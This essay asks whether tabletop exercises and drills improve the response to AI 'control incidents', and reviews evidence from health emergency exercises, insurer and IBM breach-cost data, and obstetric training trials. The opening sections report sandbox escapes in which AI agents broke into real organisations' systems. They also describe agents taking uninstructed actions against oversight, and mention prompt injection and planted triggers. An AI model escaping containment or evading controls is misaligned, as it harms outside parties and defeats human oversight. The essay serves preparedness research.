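# Do tabletop exercises improve the response to AI incidents?

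## What exercises are and what would count as improvement

In an emergency exercise, the people who would respond to a fire, an epidemic or a computer break-in work through an imagined one, either by discussing what they would do or by doing part of it. Some fields require such exercises. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) report in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* that NHS England's standards required hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years.

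AI developers are newer to the practice. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It advises developers to run drills and simulations for occasions when AI agents act outside their instructions. The advice is voluntary and rests on a belief, held by most emergency planners, that people who have rehearsed respond better to real emergencies. Testing that belief against evidence first requires some definitions.

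### One incident in four formats

Suppose a monitor at an AI company raises an alert at ten past two on a Sunday morning. Some AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer, with little human help) are supposed to be solving security puzzles inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment, but one of them has started sending requests to a stranger's web server. This incident is invented, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed sandbox escapes in the summer of 2026 in which their models broke into real organisations' systems.

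In a **tabletop exercise**, people talk through an incident without touching a computer. A facilitator describes the alert to the on-call engineer, her manager, a lawyer and a press officer, and asks each of them what happens next. After twenty minutes the facilitator hands over an inject, a piece of information that moves the scenario on or forces a decision, such as an emailed complaint from the owner of the web server that someone copied its customer records. The group may now discover that the engineer thinks she needs permission to stop the agents, that her manager thinks she doesn't, and that nobody knows who should answer the email. The format is cheap, and because the scenario can skip ahead, one afternoon can cover the first hour and the following week. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) is the standard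 American manual, says players should be told they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". But an engineer who says "I'd kill the job" has not shown that the command works, that her login still has permission to run it, or that the alert would have woken her.

A **drill** tests one task at a time. For example, someone pages an engineer at night, without warning, and times how long she takes to stop a harmless test job. A drill needs a procedure to follow and a standard to measure against, so it is of little use to a company that has not yet decided who may stop which jobs. FEMA's manual also lists a narrow focus and "performance in isolation" among the features of a drill. In a real incident, the engineer would have to judge whether an odd line in a log justified halting an expensive run. The drill does not test that judgment, because she already knows that the job must stop.

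The **functional exercise** requires judgement and usually runs in real time. Alerts arrive on a simulated dashboard, the incident team gathers in its usual channel, and staff in a back room play the server's owner, a journalist and a government official, working from a timed list of injects. The team has to decide, delegate, write the notices and keep track of who knows what. This is the format for testing command and communication under pressure, but it doesn't test the systems that the organisers have simulated. If the stop command goes to a mock-up that always reports success, the exercise won't reveal a fault in the real one.

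In a **full-scale exercise**, several organisations deploy real people and equipment. Here the company, its cloud provider, the server's owner and a government agency would all take part, and engineers would shut down a real cluster of harmless agents, cancel their credentials and rebuild the environment. This is the most realistic format but also the most expensive, and shutting down working systems is itself risky.

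Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier work in which more practical exercises exposed errors that discussion and everyday practice had missed, which fits the engineer's case. There is less evidence for matching formats to tasks in general. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) drew on more than seventy of their own public health exercises in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. They think it very likely that tabletops measure manual tasks badly and that full-scale exercises are poorly suited to long events such as pandemics, but admit that they have little beyond intuition to support this. Their panel of 61 practitioners was firmer about the effects of who attends. Without senior people, the players make different decisions or make them at the wrong level. They also have to guess what an important agency would do if it isn't there,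 and may guess wrong.

### What an exercise is for

Organisers usually want an exercise to give people practice in their roles and to reveal faults in the plan, such as a missing rule about who may stop a run. They also hope it will introduce people who will depend on each other in a crisis. Skryabina and colleagues note that participants in several earlier studies named discussion and networking as the most valuable part of a tabletop.

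An exercise can meet one of these aims without meeting another. One that goes smoothly may be good practice, but it finds no faults. A corrected plan also outlasts training, which the company loses when the trained engineers leave. Savoia and colleagues add accountability, which means showing a regulator or a board that the organisation is ready. An organisation with that aim has a reason to choose a scenario it can handle, whereas one looking for faults should choose a scenario it can't.

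### From the exercise to a better outcome

Finding faults during an exercise improves a real response only through a chain of events, any of which can fail to happen. The table shows this chain for the invented incident. The right-hand column gives the matching level in the Kirkpatrick model, a scheme from education research for judging training, which Skryabina and colleagues apply to emergency exercises.

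| Link | In the invented incident | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Staff talk through the alert | Reaction: were they satisfied with it? |
| Finding | They learn that nobody knows who may stop a run at night | Learning: what do they now know or know how to do? |
| Fix | The company gives the on-call engineer that authority and checks that her login works | No level of its own |
| Changed behaviour | At the next real alert she stops the run without phoning round | Behaviour: do they act differently? |
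| Better outcome | The agents stop before they reach the customer records | Results: does the system perform better? |

Kirkpatrick's levels describe what training does to people, so the model has no natural place for a fix, which is a change to the organisation. An exercise may also help without a fix, because the engineer may remember the discussion and act on it even if nobody rewrites the plan.

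Most of the paperwork for an exercise is meant to get the problems it reveals fixed. After the exercise, evaluators compare what people did with what the plan required and write an after-action report, which reviews what happened, what failed and what should change. Organisations also write these reports after real emergencies. Each change should become a corrective action with an owner and a deadline. In its manual, FEMA tells organisations to track every corrective action until it is complete.

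The manual's own example shows that meeting the deadlines for a corrective action does not guarantee improvement. An imaginary Central City finds that the organisations responding to chemical spills are confused about their roles. Its corrective action is to hold a seminar, with final planning due by 1 September and the invitation list due by 15 September. Neither deadline is for holding the seminar or checking that the confusion has gone, so the city could meet both and respond to its next spill exactly as before. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Skryabina and colleagues report that health services repeatedly identify the same lessons, from exercises and from real incidents, and read this as a sign that lessons often do not lead to improvements.

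Exercises could seldom improve outcomes even if solid evidence shows that they produce findings, because all four steps from exercise to outcome have to succeed. To illustrate with a made-up number, if each step had a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the one before it had, an exercise would produce a better outcome about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The satisfaction scores at the top of the table don't show whether an exercise led to repairs or a better response to an incident. Participants fill in the form as they leave the room, before the company has fixed anything or an incident has tested anyone. The scores might even mislead, because participants could prefer a comfortable session to one that showed nobody could operate the halt command. People can also feel better prepared without performing better. When Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded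 to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, those who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance about the same.

### Control incidents and near misses

The last link needs a real event, and the October 2026 guidance defines the kind at issue here. ("Super intelligence" in its title is the US government's current term for AI in general.) NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. It can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable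 or imminent risk of becoming one. If the agent in the example had found an open route to the internet and not used it, the company would probably have had a near miss.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. An agent that breaks into someone else's server causes both, but an agent also causes a control incident when it makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission.

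In this definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If the agent obeyed orders that an attacker had planted on a web page (prompt injection), the agencies would count its actions as instructed, and so would not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model into which someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger. NIST uses a broader notion elsewhere. The report it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

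The narrow definition is useful for sorting incidents afterwards. It helps less during an incident, when the engineer sees only requests going to a server where they should not go. Finding out whether somebody planted an instruction may take days of reading logs, and she has to stop the agents either way. The cause matters more later, because blocking a poisoned web page may deal with an attacker, but an agent that came up with the idea unprompted may well do so again after a restart.

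### What to measure

The guidance is organized by stage, and the stages after preparation (detect, respond, recover and report) suggest what a better response would look like.

*Time to detect* runs from the agents' first action out of bounds until someone recognises that it was out of bounds. *Time to halt* runs from the first available warning to confirmation that the agents concerned have stopped acting. The clock starts when the warning exists, so an alert that sits unread for three hours adds three hours. It stops at confirmation rather than when the command is sent, because agents may have left copies or other processes running elsewhere. *Time to notify* covers the people affected and the authorities. *Safe restart* means that the company has checked and strengthened its containment before the agents run again, and that the incident does not recur. Johnson notes that the agencies want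 executives personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they have heard the risks.

*Harm to others* matters most, but it is the worst measure for a single event because much of it depends on luck. An agent that gets into an empty server does less damage than one that finds medical records, however well people respond. Exercises could more plausibly change response times, though these can also make a company look better prepared than it is. A company that halts everything at the slightest alarm will have a short time to halt but will get little work done.

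### Why the question is hard to study

Savoia and colleagues point out that serious emergencies are so rare that researchers can make little use of statistics to find out what predicts a good response, so public health agencies have fallen back on exercises as stand-ins for emergencies. That is reasonable for managing a health department, but it would be circular to treat the results as evidence that exercises work. The paper does not examine whether performance in exercises predicts performance in real emergencies.

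AI may be different. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have taken place in the summer of 2026. If so, control incidents are common, but we know about few of them. We can learn something about detection from an escape that nobody noticed, but nothing about how well a team halts agents or warns their victims.

Organisations mostly choose how often and how seriously to rehearse, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of exercises by comparing them. A well-run company is likely to hold more exercises and also to have better logs, more experienced staff and a working halt command, so it would do better in an incident even if the exercises were worthless. This is called confounding. A third factor, here good management, makes the exercises appear to cause the better response. Bias can also make exercises look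 less effective than they are. A company that takes them up after a disaster may keep having incidents for the reasons that caused the disaster, making its exercises look useless or even harmful.

Even a complete record of one company's incident cannot show how the same people would have responded without the exercise. Comparing colleagues who attended with colleagues who did not is only a partial substitute, because those who attended may guide the others during the incident, which would make the exercise look less useful than it was. Some of the health staff whom Skryabina and colleagues interviewed described guidance of this kind.

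Organisations cause some of the difficulty themselves. Savoia and colleagues found that many agencies were unwilling to publish their exercise results for fear of criticism, and that very few used the same measures as other agencies. Much of what the agencies recorded was narrative, which is hard to combine across seventy exercises or compare with a real emergency.

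## Participant surveys and comparisons between companies

Most of the published evidence on exercises comes from surveys in which organisers ask participants, at the end of a session, whether it was useful, what they learned and how ready they now feel. A smaller amount comes from insurers and security vendors, which compare companies that run exercises with companies that don't. Both kinds tend to favour exercises.

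### What the reviews counted

Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, 65 of them from the United States. Participants generally learned more about emergency procedures, felt more competent and confident, and had a clearer idea of their own role and their partners' roles. Their organisations most often gained a list of gaps in their plans and a chance to share lessons. Only a few of the studies looked at later effects on people's daily work or on a real emergency, and the reviewers concluded that nobody knows whether the gains last or improve a response.

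In *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, De Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues (2020) sorted 62 evaluations of courses, training and exercises using a version of the Kirkpatrick levels. Forty-five measured participants' reactions and 45 measured learning (many did both). Only nine looked for changes in how individuals worked, and four for changes in the organisation.

Even these counts are generous, because the reviewers accepted people's own reports of improvement. If a nurse said that her skills had improved, they counted that as learning, and if she said that she now worked differently, they counted that as changed behaviour. Some participants also don't answer follow-up surveys. In Cathcart's 2018 evaluation, which the review includes, all 120 new members of a US task force on the Zika virus answered questions straight after their training, but only 59 answered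 the later ones. If people who had used the training were more likely to reply, the training would look more useful than it was.

The most recent health review is *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers found 353 records, added the 86 studies from the 2017 review, and kept 15. They wanted advice on designing exercises and excluded studies that only reported results, so the small number does not measure how much evidence of effectiveness exists. Ten of the 15 evaluated a single exercise, mostly through participant surveys and the reflections of its designers. Only two gave enough detail to satisfy every item on the reviewers' quality checklist. One of those two, on a virtual tabletop about emergencies involving children, surveyed participants again after one month and six months.

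Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research, based mainly on a few studies of health care and first responders. The survey of staff who responded to the 2017 attacks in Britain is one of the few attempts to study this effect in a real event. The reviews shouldn't be added together because they share material; two of them, for example, include the RAND exercises described below.

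There is less evidence from cybersecurity. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers, chosen from 140 candidates in the computing and engineering literature. Three covered how to assess participants, and only one proposed a structured method, in which observers recorded details such as whether participants acted accurately and on time, and software turned the records into a score. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, but none used a specific research method. Organisers mostly talked to participants afterwards or surveyed them. One paper suggested, as future work, studying how organisations respond to real incidents in order to design better exercises.

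Vykopal and colleagues wrote for university teachers and left out exercises with no educational goal. Some companies may well have private records of how a team that had rehearsed handled a break-in, but a search of academic papers would not find them.

### What participants can tell us

*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes a large evaluation of 31 tabletop exercises that RAND, an American policy research organisation, and its partners held with state and local health departments in 13 states from 2003 to 2006. About half the scenarios were smallpox outbreaks, and the others included plague, botulism and pandemic flu. Sessions lasted two to eight hours, and 513 people took part in all.

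Every session ended with a discussion of how it had gone. Participants then filled in forms about what they had learned, which gaps they had noticed and what had been most useful. The researchers read these forms alongside the after-action reports and agreed on the common themes. They couldn't say how many departments had struggled with each problem, because the exercises varied too much. They also pointed out that nobody had established what counts as a good performance, which makes performance hard to score.

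Their evidence about faults is better. Nearly all the departments had trouble deciding whether to set up a formal command structure and who should lead it, and many put the decision off while the imaginary outbreak grew. In a few places, police officers were surprised to learn that they were supposed to transport laboratory samples. Plans for extra hospital capacity failed under mild questioning. One participant had tents and beds ready, but no "pop-up people to staff them". We can accept findings like these without trusting anyone's opinion of the exercise, because whether the police knew about the samples is a matter of fact.

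Fixing the faults was harder. Dausey and colleagues fairly consistently saw departments rediscover gaps they knew about from earlier exercises or real events. The reasons departments hadn't fixed them included lack of time and not knowing how. RAND began having each department draft a plan for up to three priorities at the end of its session, but it never ran exercises with the same department twice, so it could not tell whether the plans led to improvements.

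Dausey and colleagues had the impression that health departments improved over the period. By the end, for instance, participating hospitals had explicit plans for discharging their less severely ill patients. Exercises may have contributed to this, but federal money had been driving preparedness work since 2001, and the later exercises involved different departments. The researchers doubt that the later departments were simply more sophisticated to begin with, partly because of how those departments described their own progress, but they say they can't be certain.

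Evaluations haven't changed much since. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) reports on PanPRET-1, a tabletop package that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed to help countries test their pandemic plans. Between July 2022 and April 2023, 57 people took part in the Cook Islands, 37 in Mongolia, 30 in Lebanon and 21 in Costa Rica. The organisers collected survey scores in every country except Lebanon, where they collected only written or spoken comments. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed or strongly agreed that, at the end of the exercise, "we are better prepared for a future health emergency".

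It is unclear what the participants were agreeing to in the survey. In Mongolia's scenario, bird flu broke out at a lake near the capital and spread to people, and the participants realised that they did not know which government agency should lead the response. They recommended setting up a high-level group to direct pandemic planning, but that group did not exist when they filled in the survey. A participant could feel better prepared because she now knew about the problem or had met her counterpart in another ministry. But the agencies would still have had to work out who was in charge if the outbreak had started the next day.

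The people behind PanPRET-1 also had an interest in finding that it worked. WHO staff developed the package, WHO staff or consultants ran it in three of the four countries, and many of the paper's authors work for WHO or for the ministries that took part. This is normal in the field and need not involve dishonesty. People who have spent months planning an exercise want it to have been worthwhile, and participants who have spent two days with them are likely to be polite in their feedback.

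The surveys give decent support to the claim that exercises expose faults and teach people about their plans, but very little to the later steps by which exercises would improve the response to an incident.

### Do companies that rehearse have fewer breaches?

Company data at least involve real incidents. In the announcement *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (August 2025), Marsh McLennan, which arranges insurance and sells advice on risk, reported that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach-response drills are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than organisations that do not. Its researchers matched companies' answers to Marsh's own security questionnaire with insurance claims. Incident response planning ranked fifth among the 12 security measures that cyber insurers track, behind measures such as hardening networks and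 monitoring logs.

It is odd that companies that hold breach exercises have fewer breaches, because the exercises mostly cover what to do once an attacker has got in. They do not stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment the following week.

Tom Reagan, who leads Marsh's cyber practice, explains the result by saying that thoughtful planning has secondary benefits, such as better security habits and stronger implementation of other controls, which reduce breaches. That could well happen. For example, a company might discover during a tabletop that half its laptops have no monitoring software, and install it.

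Marsh's data include claims and "material" events rather than every intrusion. If a rehearsed team removes an attacker within an hour, the company may have nothing to claim for. A better response would then show up in the data as a lower chance of having a recorded event.

Good management could also explain the difference, since well-managed companies may be both more likely to run exercises and less likely to suffer a breach for other reasons. Another figure in the same announcement makes this explanation hard to dismiss. Companies whose multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) can resist phishing were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than companies whose version can't. It would be surprising if discussing breaches in an exercise prevented more of them than using a login that is harder to steal.

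Marsh's announcement gives neither the number of companies nor a margin of error, so it is hard to judge how much of the 13% could be due to chance. The companies also reported their own practices, so a "regular exercise" may be a full day with the chief executive at one firm and half an hour at the end of a staff meeting at another.

### How good management could produce the same figure

A little confounding is enough to produce a difference of this size. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 1,000 companies are well run and half are badly run. Each year, 5% of the well-run companies and 10% of the badly run ones suffer a breach. Of the well-run companies, 60% rehearse, compared with 40% of the badly run ones. Rehearsal has no effect on breaches.

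| | Companies that rehearse | Of these, breached | Companies that don't | Of these, breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 300 | 15 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Badly run | 200 | 20 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 35 (7%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |

An insurer that saw only the bottom row would find breaches at 7% of the companies that rehearse and 8% of those that don't. It could truthfully report that rehearsing companies are 12.5% less likely to suffer a breach. But a badly run company that took up exercises because of this figure would still face a 10% risk.

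A real effect could produce the same gap, so the example doesn't prove that Marsh's figure is an illusion. Suppose instead that all 1,600 companies are badly run, each with a 10% risk of a breach, and that half of them start to rehearse. The exercises lead 200 of those 800 to tighten their security, which cuts their risk to 5%. The rehearsing half now has 70 breaches (60 among the 600 companies that changed nothing and 10 among the 200 that improved), while the other half has 80. The difference is again 12.5%, but here rehearsal caused all of it.

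The usual remedy for confounding is to compare companies whose other security measures are equally good. This removes the false effect in the example with 1,000 companies, but it hides a real benefit in the example with 1,600, where the exercises worked by improving those other measures. Among the companies with weak security in that example, the risk is 10% whether or not they rehearse. If Marsh is right about how rehearsal helps, adjusting for other security measures would hide the benefit it is trying to show.

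Marsh's explanation would be more plausible if companies usually tightened their security in the year after they began exercises, rather than the year before. Even that order would not prove the explanation, because a new head of security might introduce exercises first and better software a few months later.

### Does rehearsal make a breach cheaper?

An exercise would more plausibly affect the cost of a breach than whether one happens. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts an annual study of this cost, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. Ponemon interviews people at several hundred organisations that have recently had a breach. The interviewees estimate what the breach cost their organisation, including lost business, and IBM compares the average for organisations that have a particular practice with some other average.

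For several years, companies that tested their incident response plans did better in these comparisons. The table's figures for 2019 come from IBM's account of that year's edition, those for 2020 to 2022 from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* (2022), and those for 2023 from IBM (2023) and ASIS International's *How Proactive Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Costs* (2023).

| Edition | What IBM compared | Difference in average cost |
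|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Extensive testing of the plan, with the average breach | $320,000 |
| 2020 | A response team and a tested plan, with neither | $1.77 million |
| 2021 | A response team and a tested plan, with neither | $2.46 million |
| 2022 | A response team and a tested plan, with neither | $2.66 million |
| 2022 | Extensive testing of the plan, with the average breach | $246,889 |
| 2023 | High levels of planning and testing, with low levels | $1.49 million |
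| 2023 | Planning and testing, with the average breach | About $232,000 |

The two figures for 2022 differ more than tenfold, although they come from the same interviews. For the smaller one, IBM compared organisations that test extensively with an average that already includes them. For the larger one, $2.66 million, it compared organisations that had both a response team and a tested plan with those that had neither, so the figure includes the effect of the team as well as that of testing. IBM listed the larger figure among its key findings and called it a saving of 58%. The average breach cost $3.26 million with both and $5.92 million with neither, which is a saving of 45% as usually calculated. IBM's 58% comes from dividing the difference by the midpoint of the two costs.

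IBM sells security products and consulting, and Marsh makes money from cyber insurance and advice, so both have a reason to publicise the biggest difference they can find, though their figures may still be accurate.

The gap widened between 2020 and 2022, and IBM also took this as a sign that response teams and testing were saving more money each year. But the average cost for organisations that had both barely changed, from $3.32 million to $3.26 million. The gap grew because the cost for organisations with neither rose from $5.09 million to $5.92 million. Preparation may have protected the organisations that had both from a general rise, or response teams may have been becoming standard, so that the organisations still without one were increasingly those that neglected other security measures too.

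The mix of countries could matter just as much. In the 2022 edition, the average breach cost $9.44 million in the United States and $1.38 million in Brazil. Replacing ten American companies with ten Brazilian ones in a group of a hundred would therefore lower the group's average by about $800,000, even if no company responded differently. This could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which countries' companies test their plans more.

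IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers 600 organisations, examines 30 factors, each in isolation, but no longer includes incident response testing. The closest factor is "offensive security testing", in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. This tests the defences more than the people who respond. The omission does not show that rehearsal stopped working, and IBM still recommends testing response plans regularly and taking part in simulated crises, though its list no longer gives a figure for these practices.

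In IBM's 2025 list, 21 of the 30 factors were associated with cheaper breaches. The savings range from $110,772 for oversight by the board to $227,192 for DevSecOps, which means building security into software development from the start. IBM warned in 2022 that its factors can't be added together, probably because they overlap. A company that encrypts its data often also trains its staff and has a board that oversees security, so the same cheap breach counts in favour of each practice. Adding up all 21 savings would give about $3.77 million, most of the average breach cost of $4.44 million.

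Quantum security tools are associated with a saving of $196,951, more than employee training. These tools mainly protect data against future quantum computers, so it is hard to see how they could make an ordinary phishing attack cheaper to clean up. Companies that buy them probably have large security budgets and spend money on other things too. If that other spending can account for this saving, it could also account for much of the $246,889 that IBM once credited to testing response plans.

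The results may be somewhat biased in the other direction, because Ponemon studies only organisations that have had a breach. If well-prepared companies keep out less skilled attackers, the breaches they do suffer will come from more skilled ones and may cost more, which would make their preparation look less valuable than it is.

The 2026 edition, which covers 602 organisations according to IBM (2026), doesn't appear to have brought back the claim. The security vendor Cycode, in *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means*, reports that IBM again evaluated 30 factors and that DevSecOps again had the largest saving, $253,805. Neither Cycode nor the trade publication SecureWorld, in *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), gives a saving for incident response testing. The law firm Baker Donelson doesn't give one either in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*,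 although it recommends tabletop exercises and says it runs them for clients.

In the 2026 edition, breaches that organisations identified and contained within 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to how fast the organisation found and closed the security gap. If so, exercises would save a good deal of money for any company they made faster. But a breach can also last longer because the attacker was skilled or had spread through many systems, and such a breach would be expensive however well the company had rehearsed.

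## Controlled studies of rehearsal, team training and debriefing

In a randomised trial, chance determines who rehearses, so good managers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. This avoids the confounding that weakens the insurers' figures. If the rehearsing group does better by more than luck could explain, the rehearsal is the likely reason.

Researchers have seldom tested tabletops in controlled studies. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletops about treating large numbers of casualties before they reach hospital, and only one was a randomised trial.

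### Trials of tabletop exercises

That trial is *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness*, by Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues (2025). SIEVE, SORT and START are procedures for triage, which means sorting casualties by urgency. All 83 paramedic students heard the same 20-minute lecture. Then 41 spent 40 minutes on a tabletop exercise in groups of four, while the other 42 spent ten minutes learning to use a virtual reality headset and 30 minutes practising alone with it. A week later, each student triaged ten actors playing casualties. The headset group was more accurate on SORT, which involves measurements such as blood pressure, scoring 14.4 points against the tabletop group's 12.1. The differences on the other two procedures could easily have been due to chance.

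Every student had some training, so we can't tell from the trial how much the tabletop taught. Both groups improved on a written test, but the lecture alone might have achieved that. The headset students also practised alone, so each probably got more turns than a tabletop student in a group of four. They reported more confidence than the tabletop students (4.74 against 4.24 out of 5), although they were clearly better at only one of the three procedures. This is another reason to be wary of surveys of how ready people feel.

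*Learning Outcomes of High-fidelity versus Table-Top Simulation in Undergraduate Emergency Medicine Education* (Offenbacher, Petti and colleagues, 2022) found that medical students scored about as well on topics taught with a teddy bear as the patient as on topics taught with an expensive computerised mannequin. The researchers taught 55 students two topics each way, using a coin toss to set the order. The students averaged 7.3 out of 10 on multiple-choice questions about the teddy bear topics and 7.0 on the mannequin topics. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 0.22 points in the mannequin's favour to 0.68 in the teddy bear's. That is within the one-point difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. But "table-top" here means working through one patient's case, which is quite unlike a company's lawyers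 and engineers discussing an incident.

A study of 74 Iranian nurses comes closer to comparing a tabletop with no tabletop. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nurses had eight hours of lectures and half also had a two-hour tabletop about an earthquake. *Comparison of the Effect of Lecturing and Tabletop Exercise Methods* (Mirzaei, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tabletop group improved more on a questionnaire. Its attitude score rose by 11.4 points, compared with 7.4 for lectures alone, but the difference in performance was smaller, with rises of 6.1 and 5.6. The performance score also came from answers on a form. The tabletop group had two more hours of teaching and had scored higher before the teaching began.

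Some trials combine tabletops with other teaching. *Effectiveness of a Structured Disaster Management Training Program on Nurses' Disaster Readiness* randomly assigned hospital nurses to their usual monthly education or to the same education plus a two-day course of lectures, simulations, demonstrations and tabletops. The trial can't separate the effect of the tabletops from that of the rest of the course.

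None of these trials followed participants into a real incident. They also tested what individuals had learned, whereas a company may hold a tabletop mainly to find gaps in its plans, such as nobody knowing who can stop a run at night. To test whether tabletops help with this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole organisations to hold them or not, then compare how well the two groups fixed their plans and coped with incidents.

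Some weaker studies compare organisations or formats. Columbia University's *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* reports that hospitals that had held at least three exercises in three years scored higher than others in a statewide tabletop exercise simulating a chemical emergency. Those hospitals may simply have become good at tabletops. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 studies for *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* and judged that exercises in which staff move symbols of casualties around whiteboards achieve much the same as live ones. Nearly half of the studies were qualitative, and the reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, so the two formats may look similar only because their organisers report the same kinds of benefit.

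### From the simulator to the patient

Many more trials have studied medical simulation, in which staff practise on mannequins, actors or computer models. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 59 randomised studies, found that skills learned in simulations generally carry over to other settings. According to the paper, there is considerable uncertainty about this finding, and it is still unclear whether simulation improves patients' care more than cheaper training does.

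Skills practised in a simulator sometimes appear not to carry over to real situations. *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training* lists a Canadian study in which 13 junior doctors used a simulator to practise putting breathing tubes into newborn babies. Their scores improved in the simulator but not when they were tested on real babies. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a real improvement, but a company that tested its staff only in simulations could see similar gains and conclude that the training worked.

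Disaster researchers can rarely run the second test. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies and found only one that had examined behaviour and deaths in a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. The test is easier to run in maternity units, because they deliver thousands of babies a year and some births always go wrong.

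### Obstetric emergencies

In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training its midwives and doctors together in a one-day course that included drills for emergencies such as severe bleeding. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006) compared births before and after the course began. Its main measure was the rate of babies who, five minutes after birth, had an Apgar score of six or less, on a ten-point rating of a newborn's condition. That rate fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000 births, and the rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6.

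Two later trials tested this kind of training in many hospitals. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports the THISTLE trial, which used a course that grew out of the Bristol work. Every unit eventually received the training, but they started in random order, so researchers could compare trained units with units still waiting. *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017) reports the TOSTI trial, which randomly assigned units in the Netherlands to team training or none.

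| | Bristol | THISTLE | TOSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One hospital, before and after | 12 units, starting in random order | 24 units, assigned to training or none |
| Size | 19,460 births | 87,204 births | 28,657 women |
| Training | Course in the hospital | Courses that each unit ran for its own staff | One day at a simulation centre |
| Main outcome | Apgar score of six or less | Apgar score of six or less | Any of several serious complications |
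| Result | Risk ratio 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.74) | No effect found | Odds ratio 1.0 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.3) |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.51 means the risk roughly halved. For rare outcomes, odds ratios and risk ratios are almost the same.

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the Bristol figures exaggerate the effect. A before-and-after study of one hospital can't separate the course from everything else that changed there over those years. Publication bias may add to the exaggeration, since hospitals whose results got worse after training have little reason to publish them. The Bristol course also taught staff to interpret recordings of the baby's heartbeat, so the drills may not account for all of the improvement.

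But the trials may have tested weaker training than Bristol's. The Bristol team developed the course and taught it to their own colleagues, on the wards where they worked. Lenguerrand and colleagues found it harder than expected to get the Scottish units to run the courses locally, and concluded that the training had no effect as implemented. The Dutch teams trained for a single day, away from their own equipment. A company that copies another company's exercise is probably more like the Scottish units than the Bristol team.

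The outcome measures could also have hidden a benefit. Some babies are in poor condition for reasons no team could change in the delivery room, and a measure that includes them will change little when teamwork improves. The Dutch study's confidence interval is consistent with a reduction in complications of up to 20%, but not with one close to the halving seen in Bristol.

Results are more consistent for shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is out. In the Dutch trial, training halved injuries from it (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99). This was one of several secondary results and the interval almost reaches 1, so it would be weak evidence alone. But Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008), in *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, had found something similar in Bristol, where injuries fell from 9.3%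 to 2.3% of cases after training. The share of cases in which staff used no recognised manoeuvre also fell, from about half to 8%. This is the most convincing evidence here that practice can improve a real response, and it concerns an emergency with a recognisable start and an established technique.

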